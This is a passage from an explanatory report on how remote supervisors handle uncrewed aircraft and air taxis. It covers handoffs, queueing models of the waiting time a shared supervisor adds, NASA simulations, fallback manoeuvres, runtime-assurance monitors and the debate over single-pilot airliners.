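The argument for keeping the pilot involved is that the system may not detect every aircraft nearby. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder (the radio that reports its position), so following its advice can lead to a conflict with such an aircraft. In the small NASA simulation, pilots sometimes disobeyed an advisory, and Shively and Fern thought this limitation might be the reason. They considered it a strong argument for ACAS Xu, which can also issue left and right turns. An aircraft that manoeuvres by itself needs sensors that can detect at least the traffic that would have led a pilot watching the display to object.

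### Passing an aircraft from one pilot to another

A Predator B could stay airborne for more than 30 hours, so its pilots had to hand it over in flight. The pilot in the Nogales accident had taken over at three o'clock, about half an hour before the engine stopped, after a briefing he described as normal. His move between consoles was also a handover, although he was flying before and after it. He had not completed the training exercises for handovers on the ground or in the air.

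A handoff can go wrong in two ways. The controls at the new console may be set differently from those at the old one, as they were at Nogales, and a checklist can catch that. The new pilot may also not yet know what the aircraft is doing, which a checklist cannot easily fix. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived up to half an hour early to learn what the plant was doing.

In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and dispatchers how handoffs should work for large uncrewed cargo aircraft. The scenarios gave each pilot several aircraft, but most of the advice would also apply to a pilot with only one. For planned handoffs, the experts wanted the new pilot to watch over the current pilot's shoulder before taking control. They also wanted pilots who work in the same region to sit together, so that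 whoever takes over already knows the weather and traffic. They were less sure about having both pilots temporarily share responsibility, because it ties up two people, and they could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass.

In an unplanned handoff, most of the pilots would keep the aircraft that was in trouble and hand over the ones that were flying normally. This makes sense when time is short, because a newcomer would have to notice and identify everything the first pilot already has while the emergency continues. The experts made an exception for busy airspace. A normal flight on approach to a major airport may be harder to explain than a troubled one in cruise, so it might be better to hand over the troubled one. Another option was to leave the aircraft with its pilot and have a colleague take over some of the work.

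These are experienced people's judgements about operations that mostly do not exist yet, and they do not include how many seconds a handoff takes. At Nogales, a handoff made without following the checklist stopped the engine immediately.

### Cars and ships

Researchers have timed takeovers in cars far more often than in uncrewed aircraft. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Response time is measured to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which may come before the driver has effective control. Experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over. Takeovers on ships appear to be slower. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues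 (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeovers of more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey that suggests minutes for merchant ships. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* adds that estimates of about 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room. Neither the car nor the ship figures apply directly to flight. A driver at the wheel can see the road, feel the car move and usually brake to a stop. A ship's operator ashore is as remote as a drone pilot, but a ship changes course slowly, and many vessels can stop or hold their position while someone works out what is wrong. An aeroplane has to keep moving, and a mistake can make it lose height as well as time.

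## From one aircraft to many: the waiting time a shared supervisor adds

A remote pilot with one aircraft can turn to an alert as soon as it sounds, but a supervisor with ten may be busy with another aircraft. The aircraft in trouble then has to wait, and how long depends on what the other nine are doing. A person who would respond within ten seconds when supervising one aircraft may take minutes when supervising ten.

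### Neglect time and fan-out

Robotics researchers made an early estimate of how many vehicles one person can run. They defined neglect time as how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long a person needs to restore it. They called the number of vehicles the fan-out:

**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. While it flies alone, the person can help ten others, so the fan-out is 11. This limit is optimistic because it assumes that the person works without a break and that the drones need help in strict rotation. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and the person has no spare time to catch up.

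Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each drone in the example waits two minutes before it gets help, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6. A drone may wait because the person is helping another one, or because the person has not noticed that it needs help.

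Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves, but each person had to change the drones' plans 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another. On average, the drones waited 81.5 seconds while the person worked on the problem, 35 seconds while the person dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the person had not noticed the problem.

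Cummings and Mitchell do not specify whether these are averages for each problem or for a whole session, so the proportions are more useful than the seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. A problem counted as unnoticed if the person was not doing anything else at the time. The researchers tracked activity mainly through mouse clicks, so some of this time may have been silent thought, but the queue was still the smallest part of the delay.

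Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested how to spread the work, but people using it focused so much on adjusting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

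Fan-out also leaves out how long a failing aircraft waits for the supervisor's attention. It measures how many vehicles a person can keep working acceptably, but a supervisor could do that all day and still reach one failing aircraft too late.

### The wait in a queue

Queueing theory gives a better idea of the delay. Assume that problems arise at random and independently, that one supervisor handles them in order, and that handling times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. If *s* is the average handling time and *b* is the share of time the supervisor is busy, then:

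**mean wait = *s* × *b* / (1 − *b*)**

Suppose each aircraft has one problem an hour, which takes two minutes on average to handle. Three aircraft keep the supervisor busy for six minutes an hour, or 10% of the time, so the mean wait is 2 × 0.1 / 0.9 minutes, about 13 seconds. With ten aircraft, the supervisor is busy for a third of the time and the mean wait is one minute.

| Aircraft | Supervisor busy | Mean wait, all problems | Mean wait if the supervisor is busy | Chance of waiting over a minute |
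|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 13 seconds | 2 minutes 13 seconds | 6% |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 24% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 56% |

Going from ten aircraft to 20 doubles the supervisor's work but quadruples the mean wait. Individual waits also vary widely around the mean. With three aircraft, the supervisor attends to nine problems in ten immediately, but the tenth waits for more than two minutes. If that tenth problem were a runaway failure that left four seconds to respond, the supervisor would be too late, however quick their reactions.

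Supervisors can interrupt a routine task to handle an urgent problem, which then waits little longer than the time they need to switch. But they can do this only if the alert shows that the problem is urgent. An error that triggers no alert doesn't enter the queue until somebody notices it.

Giving each supervisor fewer aircraft shortens the queue but can leave the supervisor with too little to do. Earlier research suggests that people perform worse when they are busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. In this example, a supervisor would need between 12 and 21 aircraft to stay within those limits, and the mean wait would be between 80 seconds and nearly five minutes. A supervisor with three aircraft would have almost no queue but would have nothing to handle for 54 minutes of every hour, and people who only watch tend to stop noticing things.

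### When every aircraft needs help at once

The formula badly underestimates waiting times when one event causes problems on several aircraft at once. Suppose each of the ten aircraft still has one problem an hour, but a thunderstorm causes all ten at the same moment. The first aircraft gets help immediately, and the last waits 18 minutes while the supervisor helps the other nine. The average wait is nine minutes instead of one. The supervisor does the same amount of work over the hour, so a workload figure would not show the difference. With three aircraft, the average wait rises from 13 seconds to two minutes, and the last aircraft waits four minutes.

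Aircraft in one fleet share the weather and may also use the same network, landing sites and software. If a network fault cuts off all ten, each needs a fallback manoeuvre. When the connection returns, the supervisor may find ten aircraft holding or landing in unplanned places, all needing attention at once. A software error can have a similar effect if all ten use the same faulty forecast and divert to the same foggy airport.

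One command to the whole fleet can remove this queue. The Wing pilots in the Oregon State University evaluation could pause all deliveries when the weather turned bad, which takes about as long for 20 drones as for two. A single command works when the same response suits every aircraft, but air taxis under air traffic control may each need a different clearance, which the supervisor has to request one at a time. Someone also has to notice the bad weather before pausing deliveries, and the Wing pilots did not always notice it.

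### Traffic alerts with one, three and five aircraft

NASA directly measured a short queue in a simulation with 15 military drone pilots. Monk, Rorie and colleagues describe the simulation in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Each pilot flew 40-minute missions with one, three and five large drones. The pilots sent the drones to circle over points on a map and had to avoid other aircraft when an alert sounded. They could see the full traffic display for only one drone at a time.

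| Measure | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from alert to first manoeuvre | 12.1 seconds | 15.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Conflicts that ended too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Mean extra time circling after a task was over | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Mean number of missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

When only one drone was in conflict, the number of drones a pilot supervised made no significant difference to response time. Average response times rose with three or five drones because the researchers sometimes set off two alerts at once. Pilots usually dealt first with the drone on their display, and the other waited about 30 seconds for its first manoeuvre, twice as long as a drone that was the only one in conflict. RTCA's timeline allows 25 seconds for the pilot's response and the conversation with air traffic control,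 so the delay used up some of the time meant for the second drone's manoeuvre. Sometimes the pilot was unaware of the second conflict until it became more urgent and another alert sounded.

Supervising five drones barely affected the pilots' responses to alerts but greatly delayed the tasks they had to remember or notice for themselves. No sound signaled when a drone had circled for long enough, and with five drones the pilots left it circling for more than three and a half minutes too long. They were also slower to send a drone back to its route after avoiding traffic, because nothing signaled that the conflict was over. These delays are probably a better guide to how a supervisor would handle a silent error than the response times to alerts are.

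The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three drones at most. Around 70% would have accepted automatic avoidance of urgent conflicts, especially when they were dealing with something else. Monk and colleagues thought software could also return the drones to their routes, although it would need to find a path free of traffic and leave room for coordination with controllers.

### False alarms also join the queue

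An alert helps only if people can rely on it. In drone simulations in the mid-2000s, Dixon and Wickens found that frequent false alarms made people less ready to act on an alert. They also found that when the system missed faults, people kept checking the gauges themselves and had less attention for other tasks.

When one person supervises several aircraft, a false alarm on one also delays help for the others. Suppose each of the ten aircraft in the queueing example sets off one false alarm an hour, and ruling it out takes as long as handling a real problem. The supervisor's work then doubles, and the mean wait rises from one minute to four. Dismissing alerts quickly would shorten the queue, but the supervisor will eventually dismiss an alert about a real problem.

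NASA researchers saw early signs of this at Langley Research Center, where they built MPATH, a ground control station for studying people who supervise drones. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues report that operators with only one aircraft usually got several needless error messages per flight. One operator did not notice until after a flight that the link had been lost. Another noticed, but was told that this was normal.

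The team also had one person control two aircraft at once, one real and one simulated. Pop-up messages got in the way when the operator switched between them. Politowicz and colleagues recommended one-click switching and a step in which the operator confirms which aircraft is selected before sending a command. The confirmation slightly lengthens every response but lowers the risk of sending a command to the wrong aircraft.

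### Radio calls for twelve air taxis

Routine work alone can keep aircraft waiting for a shared supervisor. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler estimated how long air taxis would wait for one remote pilot to make their radio calls. A northbound flight from San Jose to San Francisco needed seven calls, such as requests to depart or to cross an airport's airspace. The researchers timed 1,075 calls from an earlier simulation with 12 pilots and found that they averaged about 14 seconds. To find how often calls would arise, they simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to 12 aircraft. They then used the queueing formula to calculate the wait.

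| Aircraft | Pilot busy with calls | Mean wait | Calls made without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 seconds | 72% |
| 8 | 55% | 17.5 seconds | 45% |
| 12 | 80% | 56.3 seconds | 20% |

In one simulated period with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break, so an air taxi with an engine problem would have had to interrupt.

The 56-second estimate may be too high because the real calls were more alike in length than the formula assumes. Correcting for this brings the wait down to about 32 seconds if calls arrive at random. But Saephan and Sadler also assumed that the pilot switches between aircraft instantly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic and which certainly makes the estimate too low. If each switch took just three seconds, a pilot with 12 aircraft would be busy about 98% of the time, and the uncorrected formula would give a mean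 wait of 11 minutes. When the pilot is already busy almost all the time, small changes in the work matter more than the number of aircraft. The calculation also leaves out all the pilot's other tasks, including watching the aircraft.

In the earlier simulation, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale. Some used the wrong callsign or radio frequency, but such errors were common with four aircraft too.

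### From four vehicles to ten

The Langley researchers also asked operators how they would manage as the number of vehicles grew. Aerospace America reported that the researchers flew five real drones at once, with a separate person watching each, and then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. Operators who were shown static pictures of a screen with ten vehicles worried that there was too much information to follow. The team concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new kind of display.

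The evidence consists of opinions about mock-ups, and nobody timed a response with ten vehicles, so it does not support a firm limit of four aircraft. A consultant who heard the presentation nevertheless took the results to mean that more than four would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation, because the number depends on what the operator has to do.

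The operators did agree that they could focus on only one problem at a time, so it matters what they forget about the other aircraft meanwhile. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe an experiment on this, called DRACO. Participants watch recordings of two or four air taxis while a memory task interrupts them for varying lengths of time. The recording then stops, and they answer questions about where each aircraft is, how high it is and what it is doing. The researchers planned to test 30 people and had tested eight by October 2024, when they presented the design without results.

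They expected longer interruptions to make people's picture of the traffic less accurate. An earlier experiment they cite gives this some support. Students watched one, two or three videos of vehicles, and those who were interrupted understood less of what was happening, although they did not perceive significantly less. An interrupted supervisor might still be able to point to every aircraft on the map but might not realise that one is running low on fuel.

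*Lessons Learned*, by Braun (2025), describes a NASA simulation in which 11 people each ran six drones that dropped supplies after a hurricane. They chose destinations, scheduled launches, avoided hazards and dealt with failures such as the loss of GPS. A typical participant completed 83% of the tasks, but one completed only 55%. Scheduling was particularly difficult because a traffic management system rejected launches that were too close together, and people had to work out new times. Software could easily suggest a free slot. The study does not include response times, but the gap between 83% and 55% is another reason not to base limits on the typical person.

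### The case for higher ratios

Delivery companies already give one person far more aircraft than these experiments suggest. Chancey and Politowicz cite a 2021 account of Zipline in which one person oversaw 24 drones. The argument for such ratios is that a small delivery drone follows a planned route, lands by itself and seldom needs help. If each of 24 drones needs one minute of attention every ten hours, the supervisor is busy 4% of the time and a drone that needs help waits 2.5 seconds on average. That wait is shorter than for three air taxis with a problem every hour.

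The Oregon State evaluation, part of the FAA-sponsored university research programme ASSURE, supports this argument for ordinary conditions. Julie Adams presented its results at a July 2025 meeting on operations where a few people run many aircraft (m:N Working Group, *Meeting Summary*, 2025). Wing's pilots supervised between 10 and 24 "nests", the sites from which its drones fly. Their workload stayed low to moderate, and neither workload nor situation awareness differed much with the number of nests. Their awareness was slightly better when more drones were in the air, perhaps because they had more to do.

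Adams concluded that the need to communicate affected pilots more than the number of drones did, which fits the results for radio calls. In the same evaluation, pilots' situation awareness fell when two traffic conflicts occurred together, even though their measured workload was at its lowest. A regulator who looked only at workload would therefore have mistaken this condition for the easiest.

Approved ratios are mostly lower than 24. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the meeting that European operators typically assign one person to four drones, and that some assign one to ten on flights beyond the pilot's sight. Regulators there base the limit on a risk assessment that includes the workload expected when something goes wrong. In New Zealand, one person may run at most three crop-spraying drones. In the United States, seven companies were making deliveries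 under FAA-approved procedures, but the FAA's representative did not give their ratios.

At the other extreme, two pilots flew 600 drones in a European light show, with four observers and a project manager. The ratio of 300 drones per pilot leaves out those five other people. Such a show can also be stopped as a whole, so nobody has to rescue the drones one by one.

Teams could also reduce waiting in everyday operations. In the queueing example, when two supervisors have ten aircraft each, a problem waits an average of one minute. If they share all 20 and whoever is free takes the next problem, the average wait falls to 15 seconds. In practice, handing over an unfamiliar aircraft would take up some of the time saved. Hately also described operations in which adding a second person caused confusion because nobody had clearly defined the two roles.

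### One supervisor and three air taxis

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seat air taxi with no pilot aboard. On 15 July 2026, it announced that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft (Wisk, 2026). That ratio looks modest compared with those above, but the aircraft will carry passengers and fly among airliners.

The supervisors worked at Wisk's laboratory in California and talked to air traffic controllers in a NASA airport simulator. The aircraft flew set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, among conventional traffic, and the controllers used their existing tools and procedures. Wisk and NASA wrote some routine scenarios and some in which something went wrong. They measured how quickly supervisors answered the controllers, how long tasks were delayed, what the supervisors knew about the situation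 and how hard they felt they were working.

These are the right things to measure, but Wisk's announcement does not give the results, the number of supervisors who took part, how many problems they faced or whether they missed any. Wisk said the trial substantiated the feasibility of the ratio, but nobody outside the project can check that without those figures. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists the same measures, also without results. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026), Wisk considers the ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. This gives the company a strong commercial interest in the answer, which is a good reason to publish the data. AIN also reports that Wisk did not say when the work might move from simulation to flight.

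Even excellent simulation results would show little about rare errors. To be 95% confident that supervisors mishandle fewer than one problem in 1,000, researchers would need to see them handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake. At one problem every ten minutes, that would take 500 hours of simulation. Problems that frequent would also keep the supervisors more alert than months of normal flights. The scenarios also could not include a bad decision that nobody foresaw. Noticing such a decision without an alert takes a different ability from answering a controller's call promptly.

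## The 2020s: which emergencies can be left to a remote supervisor

A supervisor overseeing three air taxis will sometimes be busy when one of them needs help. That is acceptable only if the aircraft can handle its most urgent problems alone, so the first question is how much time each kind of emergency allows for a response.

| Time available | Examples | Who can act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | A runaway roll servo; a loss of lift while hovering near the ground | Only the aircraft |
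| 5 to 60 seconds | Another aircraft on a collision course; a total loss of thrust after take-off | The aircraft, and sometimes a supervisor who is free and gets a clear alert |
| Several minutes | A diversion towards fog; a blocked landing site | A supervisor, if something prompts them to look |

An air taxi that loses a third of its lift while hovering at 50 feet will hit the ground in about three seconds if nothing replaces that lift. In Beringer and Harris's simulator, the median pilot had both hands near the controls and still took 3.1 seconds just to respond to a runaway roll servo. A supervisor on the ground cannot reliably respond faster, even when watching only one aircraft.

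A remote supervisor may be able to handle an emergency that allows 5 to 60 seconds for a response. NASA's remote pilots took about 12 seconds on average to start avoiding traffic when they were flying one drone and had an alert. But in the earlier queueing example, a supervisor with ten aircraft was busy a third of the time. Some decisions also take too long even when the supervisor is free, as the 35-second delay in the Hudson River simulations showed. Designers can use the supervisor as a backup in these emergencies, but should not make the aircraft depend on the supervisor.

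A supervisor who has several minutes can telephone an airport, ask a colleague or compare two landing sites. The difficulty, as in the fog example, is noticing that a decision is needed.

A supervisor who relies on alerts has only the time left after the alert sounds, so an error can also fall into a shorter band than its total time suggests. The Turkish Airlines crew had about 103 seconds from the start of the autothrottle error, but only about five seconds after the stick shaker started.

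### The case for leaving urgent problems to the aircraft

Wisk has designed its air taxi around this division of work. Software that follows set rules and procedures flies the aircraft and handles failures, while a supervisor oversees it. AVweb reports that NASA is studying remote supervision partly because of growing demand for cargo flights, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots. There is also a strong safety argument for the design.

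People are slow to take over, and some who act quickly make things worse. The Air France co-pilot stalled the aircraft less than a minute after it lost its airspeed readings. A supervisor who can only command the aircraft to hold, divert or land could not have caused that stall. The aircraft can also reject a command that would fly it into a hill or drain its battery. This leaves the supervisor with decisions where outside knowledge helps and a minute's delay does little harm.

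The best evidence that an aircraft can handle an urgent problem without a pilot's help comes from fighters. Since 2014, the US Air Force's F-16s have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Many times a second, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The system does nothing until the path has almost no margin above the ground, then flies the pull-up and returns control to the pilot. It waits this long because its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions.

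In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and told him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. The instructor was in much the same position as a remote supervisor, except that he could not send the aircraft a command.

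Garmin's Autoland takes over for longer, flying the aircraft until it has stopped on a runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces its plan by radio, and lands. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for a single-engine Piper.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland started automatically because of the low pressure, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots were conscious throughout and chose to leave the system on because of the mountains, cloud and ice. But the automated radio message had reported "pilot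 incapacitation". The system had responded correctly to the cabin pressure but could not detect the pilots' condition.

One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 5%. Garmin's tests add much more evidence, but they cover the situations its engineers thought of. Autoland and the F-16's system also have a narrower task than an autonomous air taxi. They step in after a pilot has flown most of the trip, and a conscious pilot can override a wrong decision.

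Wisk has only begun to show that its aircraft can do more. Its current model's first flight, at Hollister, California, included a vertical take-off, a hover and some stabilised manoeuvres (Australian Flying, *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL*, 2026). In November 2026 the company opened a landing pad there to test navigation in poor visibility and landings without GPS, both of which an aircraft must be capable of if it has to land without help (AIN, *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing*, 2026). No electric air taxi, with or without a pilot, earned FAA type certification in 2026 (AIN, *The year in eVTOLs*, 2026).

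### Buying time with a fallback manoeuvre

A lost link is the simplest emergency to assign, because the supervisor cannot help at all. The aircraft and the ground station normally exchange signals at short intervals. When the signals stop, the aircraft starts a timer. If the timer runs out, the aircraft sets its transponder to the code for a lost link, which alerts controllers, and begins a fallback manoeuvre, which may be to continue along its route, climb to regain the signal or circle at an agreed point. If the link does not return by a set time, the aircraft flies to a landing site that its operator chose in advance.

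The length of the timer is a compromise. Links often drop for a second or two, and an aircraft that left its route each time would be a nuisance to controllers. But if the timer runs for 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 120 knots travels a nautical mile before it reacts. The aircraft therefore has to respond to an urgent problem without waiting for the link to return.

Goodloe, Neogi and Humphrey, in *Challenges in Safe Remote Operations*, list protections for a drone that loses its link, including full autonomous operation, automatic collision avoidance, automatic landing at preset sites and a geofence, which is a boundary the drone must not cross. They also ask whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. A space probe can switch to a quiet mode and wait for engineers on Earth, but a drone has to keep using energy to stay in the air, so its fallback must eventually end in a landing.

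A fallback also depends on which equipment still works. The Nogales crew expected their Predator B to climb, but it could not do so without engine power. A good fallback therefore needs several versions, and the aircraft must be able to detect which ones it can still fly.

When a fallback does work, it can move an emergency into a slower band. An aircraft that turns away from a storm by itself gives the supervisor several minutes to choose a new destination. How many minutes depends on its energy:

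**holding time = (energy left − energy needed to land) / power used while circling**

A hypothetical air taxi has 25 kilowatt-hours left in its battery. It uses 100 kilowatts when circling on its wings and 400 when hovering, and it needs one minute of hovering to land. Landing uses 6.7 kilowatt-hours, which leaves enough for 11 minutes of circling. If the aircraft had to hover the whole time, it could stay up for less than four minutes, including the landing. Each extra minute of hovering over a blocked pad would use as much energy as four minutes of circling. With a real battery, landing would be harder still, because it needs the most power when the charge is lowest. By comparison, a jet airliner normally has to plan to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel left.

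Eleven minutes is plenty of time for a supervisor to deal with one aircraft, but not with a fleet. Suppose a network fault sends ten of these air taxis into a hold at once, each directly above a landing pad. The link returns almost immediately, and one supervisor needs two minutes to deal with each aircraft. After ten minutes, the supervisor has dealt with five and has too little time left for the sixth. The other five must therefore be able to land without the supervisor's approval, even though none of the ten had an urgent problem at the start.

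### When the aircraft itself is wrong

An aircraft may not detect that its own decision is wrong. Rechecking the plan with the same software will not help if the check uses the same forecast and assumption.

Developers reply that a second, independent device can do the checking. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The main software may be too complicated to test fully, but the monitor is simple enough to test thoroughly and has the authority to overrule it. It typically works like this:

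1. The monitor measures the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, preferably with its own sensors.
2. It predicts where the aircraft will be a moment later if the main software stays in control.
3. It checks whether a simple backup manoeuvre would still work from there.
4. If so, it leaves the main software alone and repeats the check.
5. If not, it disconnects the main software and starts the backup manoeuvre at once.

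The F-16 system follows the same pattern, with the pilot in place of the main software. For a geofence, the third step is a short calculation. A drone flying at speed *v* that reacts after a delay *t* and then brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a stopping distance of:

***d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a***

At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres to stop. If it had to wait ten seconds for a supervisor, it would need 250 metres. In a town, a margin that wide could close off much of the drone's intended airspace. Goodloe and colleagues describe SAFEGUARD, a NASA geofencing device, as rugged and "highly assured".

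A monitor like this turns some silent errors into alerts. If it intervenes, the supervisor learns that the main software was about to break a limit and can take the aircraft out of service. But the monitor can check only written rules about things the aircraft can measure. It could block a diversion to an airport already in fog, but it could not catch a diversion to one where fog will form in 20 minutes unless it had a better forecast than the main software, and a monitor that made its own forecasts would no longer be simple.

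The monitor can also make the same mistakes as the main software. If both use the same map and it lacks a crane that went up last week, neither will account for the crane. Goodloe and colleagues distinguish a component that stops working from one that can send different wrong information to different parts of the system (a "Byzantine" fault). A sensor with a Byzantine fault might send a believable height to the monitor and a wrong one to the autopilot.

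Giving an automatic monitor authority over the controls also creates a new way to lose the aircraft. MCAS on the 737 MAX was an automatic safeguard that acted on data from one faulty sensor. A monitor that compares several sensors and can act only briefly is less likely to cause a crash, but each limit also prevents it from stopping some real emergencies. A monitor that triggers without cause once in a million flights may do more harm than the rare error it prevents.

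Errors that nobody foresaw are the hardest for any monitor. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure. Pilots therefore had to deal with a malfunction without set instructions in about a quarter of all the incidents. Neogi and colleagues conclude that electric air taxis will continue to need people for this adaptability for the foreseeable future.

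That figure counts only the incidents that pilots saved, so it cannot show how these compare with the ones they made worse. The lack of a checklist also does not mean that the crew had to act within seconds. When they had minutes, a supervisor on the ground might also have been able to improvise, if the aircraft sent down enough information.

### The case for keeping pilots aboard

In *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019), the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, argues that every airliner should have two pilots. One flies while the other checks the instruments, runs checklists and watches the first for mistakes or signs of illness. ALPA cites 39 cases of pilots becoming medically incapacitated in flight between 1993 and 1998. It also cites FAA data showing that only one flight in ten follows the plan the crew first entered in the computer.

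ALPA does not think a pilot on the ground can replace the second pilot in the cockpit. In NASA simulations, two pilots in separate rooms were confused about who was doing what far more often than pilots sitting together, because they could not see each other nod or reach for a switch. ALPA adds that encrypting the data link against attackers can delay signals, often by seconds.

ALPA, the pilots' union, has an interest in the number of pilots, and some of its evidence is weaker than it suggests. Changes of plan are mostly routine, and a remote supervisor could make many of them by sending the aircraft a command. ALPA also says the 2017 NASA study of 737 crews found single-pilot flying unacceptably risky in an emergency, but that finding rests largely on the pilots' own ratings, and they all landed safely.

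The details of the study are stronger evidence than the ratings. Werfelman quotes the researchers on what the second pilot contributed. When the rudder trim ran away, holding the aircraft straight was hard physical work, and two pilots could take turns. Other crews used uneven engine thrust to help balance the fuel, or remembered that Grand Junction in Colorado had a suitable airport that few airlines used. A supervisor on the ground could suggest Grand Junction just as well. Using thrust to balance the fuel depends on knowing the aircraft and seeing how it responds, which is harder from a distance. Nobody on the ground can help hold a rudder pedal, so an aircraft without pilots must be able to fly straight without that help.

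### Waking the second pilot

Some manufacturers have proposed a smaller change, in which two pilots would still be aboard but one would fly during cruise while the other slept. Airbus has worked on the idea for its A350. Long-haul pilots already sleep in turns, but airlines put three or four on each flight so that two are always at the controls.

EASA commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR to study this arrangement, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. The study, which EASA published in 2025, could not sufficiently show that, with present cockpits, one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing. Nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions, and toilet breaks would need a solution. The study also found that the resting pilot could be affected by sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow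 thinking that follow waking.

Sleep inertia is usually worst in the first few minutes after waking and fades over roughly half an hour, although it can last longer after deep sleep or in the middle of the night. Under EASA's existing guidance on short cockpit naps, a pilot waits 20 minutes after the nap before taking control again. A sleeping pilot therefore needs longer to take over than almost any remote supervisor described so far.

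In January 2011, the first officer of an Air Canada Boeing 767 over the Atlantic woke from a nap of about 75 minutes. The captain mentioned a military transport coming the other way, 1,000 feet below. The first officer mistook the planet Venus for the aircraft. When he saw the real one, he thought it was about to hit them and pushed the nose down towards it. The captain pulled back up, but 14 passengers and two cabin crew were hurt. The first officer responded quickly, but his response would have been much more dangerous without an alert colleague beside him.

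The NASA study provides little evidence on this, because its resting pilots were awake, wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight. Werfelman reports that one participant accepted the idea if the resting pilot could be back within 90 seconds. The Air France captain returned to the cockpit in 97 seconds, by which time the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. A pilot who is back in the seat within 90 seconds may also not yet be ready to fly.

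The industry replies that the sleeping pilot would not have to be ready so soon. One pilot would fly alone only in cruise, when a crew usually has height and time to spare. Cockpit systems would monitor that pilot for drowsiness or illness, and the aircraft would handle the first minutes of an emergency. The A350 can already carry out an emergency descent automatically if the cabin loses pressure and the crew do not respond. Both pilots might also be fresher for the landing, and pilots in the NASA study agreed that the arrangement could reduce fatigue. The researchers thought it had promise if the cockpit could reliably detect an impaired pilot, but considered existing automation inadequate for the job.

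This answer depends on the aircraft being able to look after itself, which Wisk also needs. If an airliner can do so for 20 minutes, a sleeping pilot has time to wake up properly, but a supervisor on the ground who is already awake could make a slow decision sooner. The advantages of being aboard matter most if the automation has failed in a way its designers did not expect.

### What the rules require in late 2026

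The American rule closest to completion is Part 108, for drones flown beyond the operator's sight. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it, and the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July, according to Ryan. The details below therefore come from the 2025 proposal and may change.

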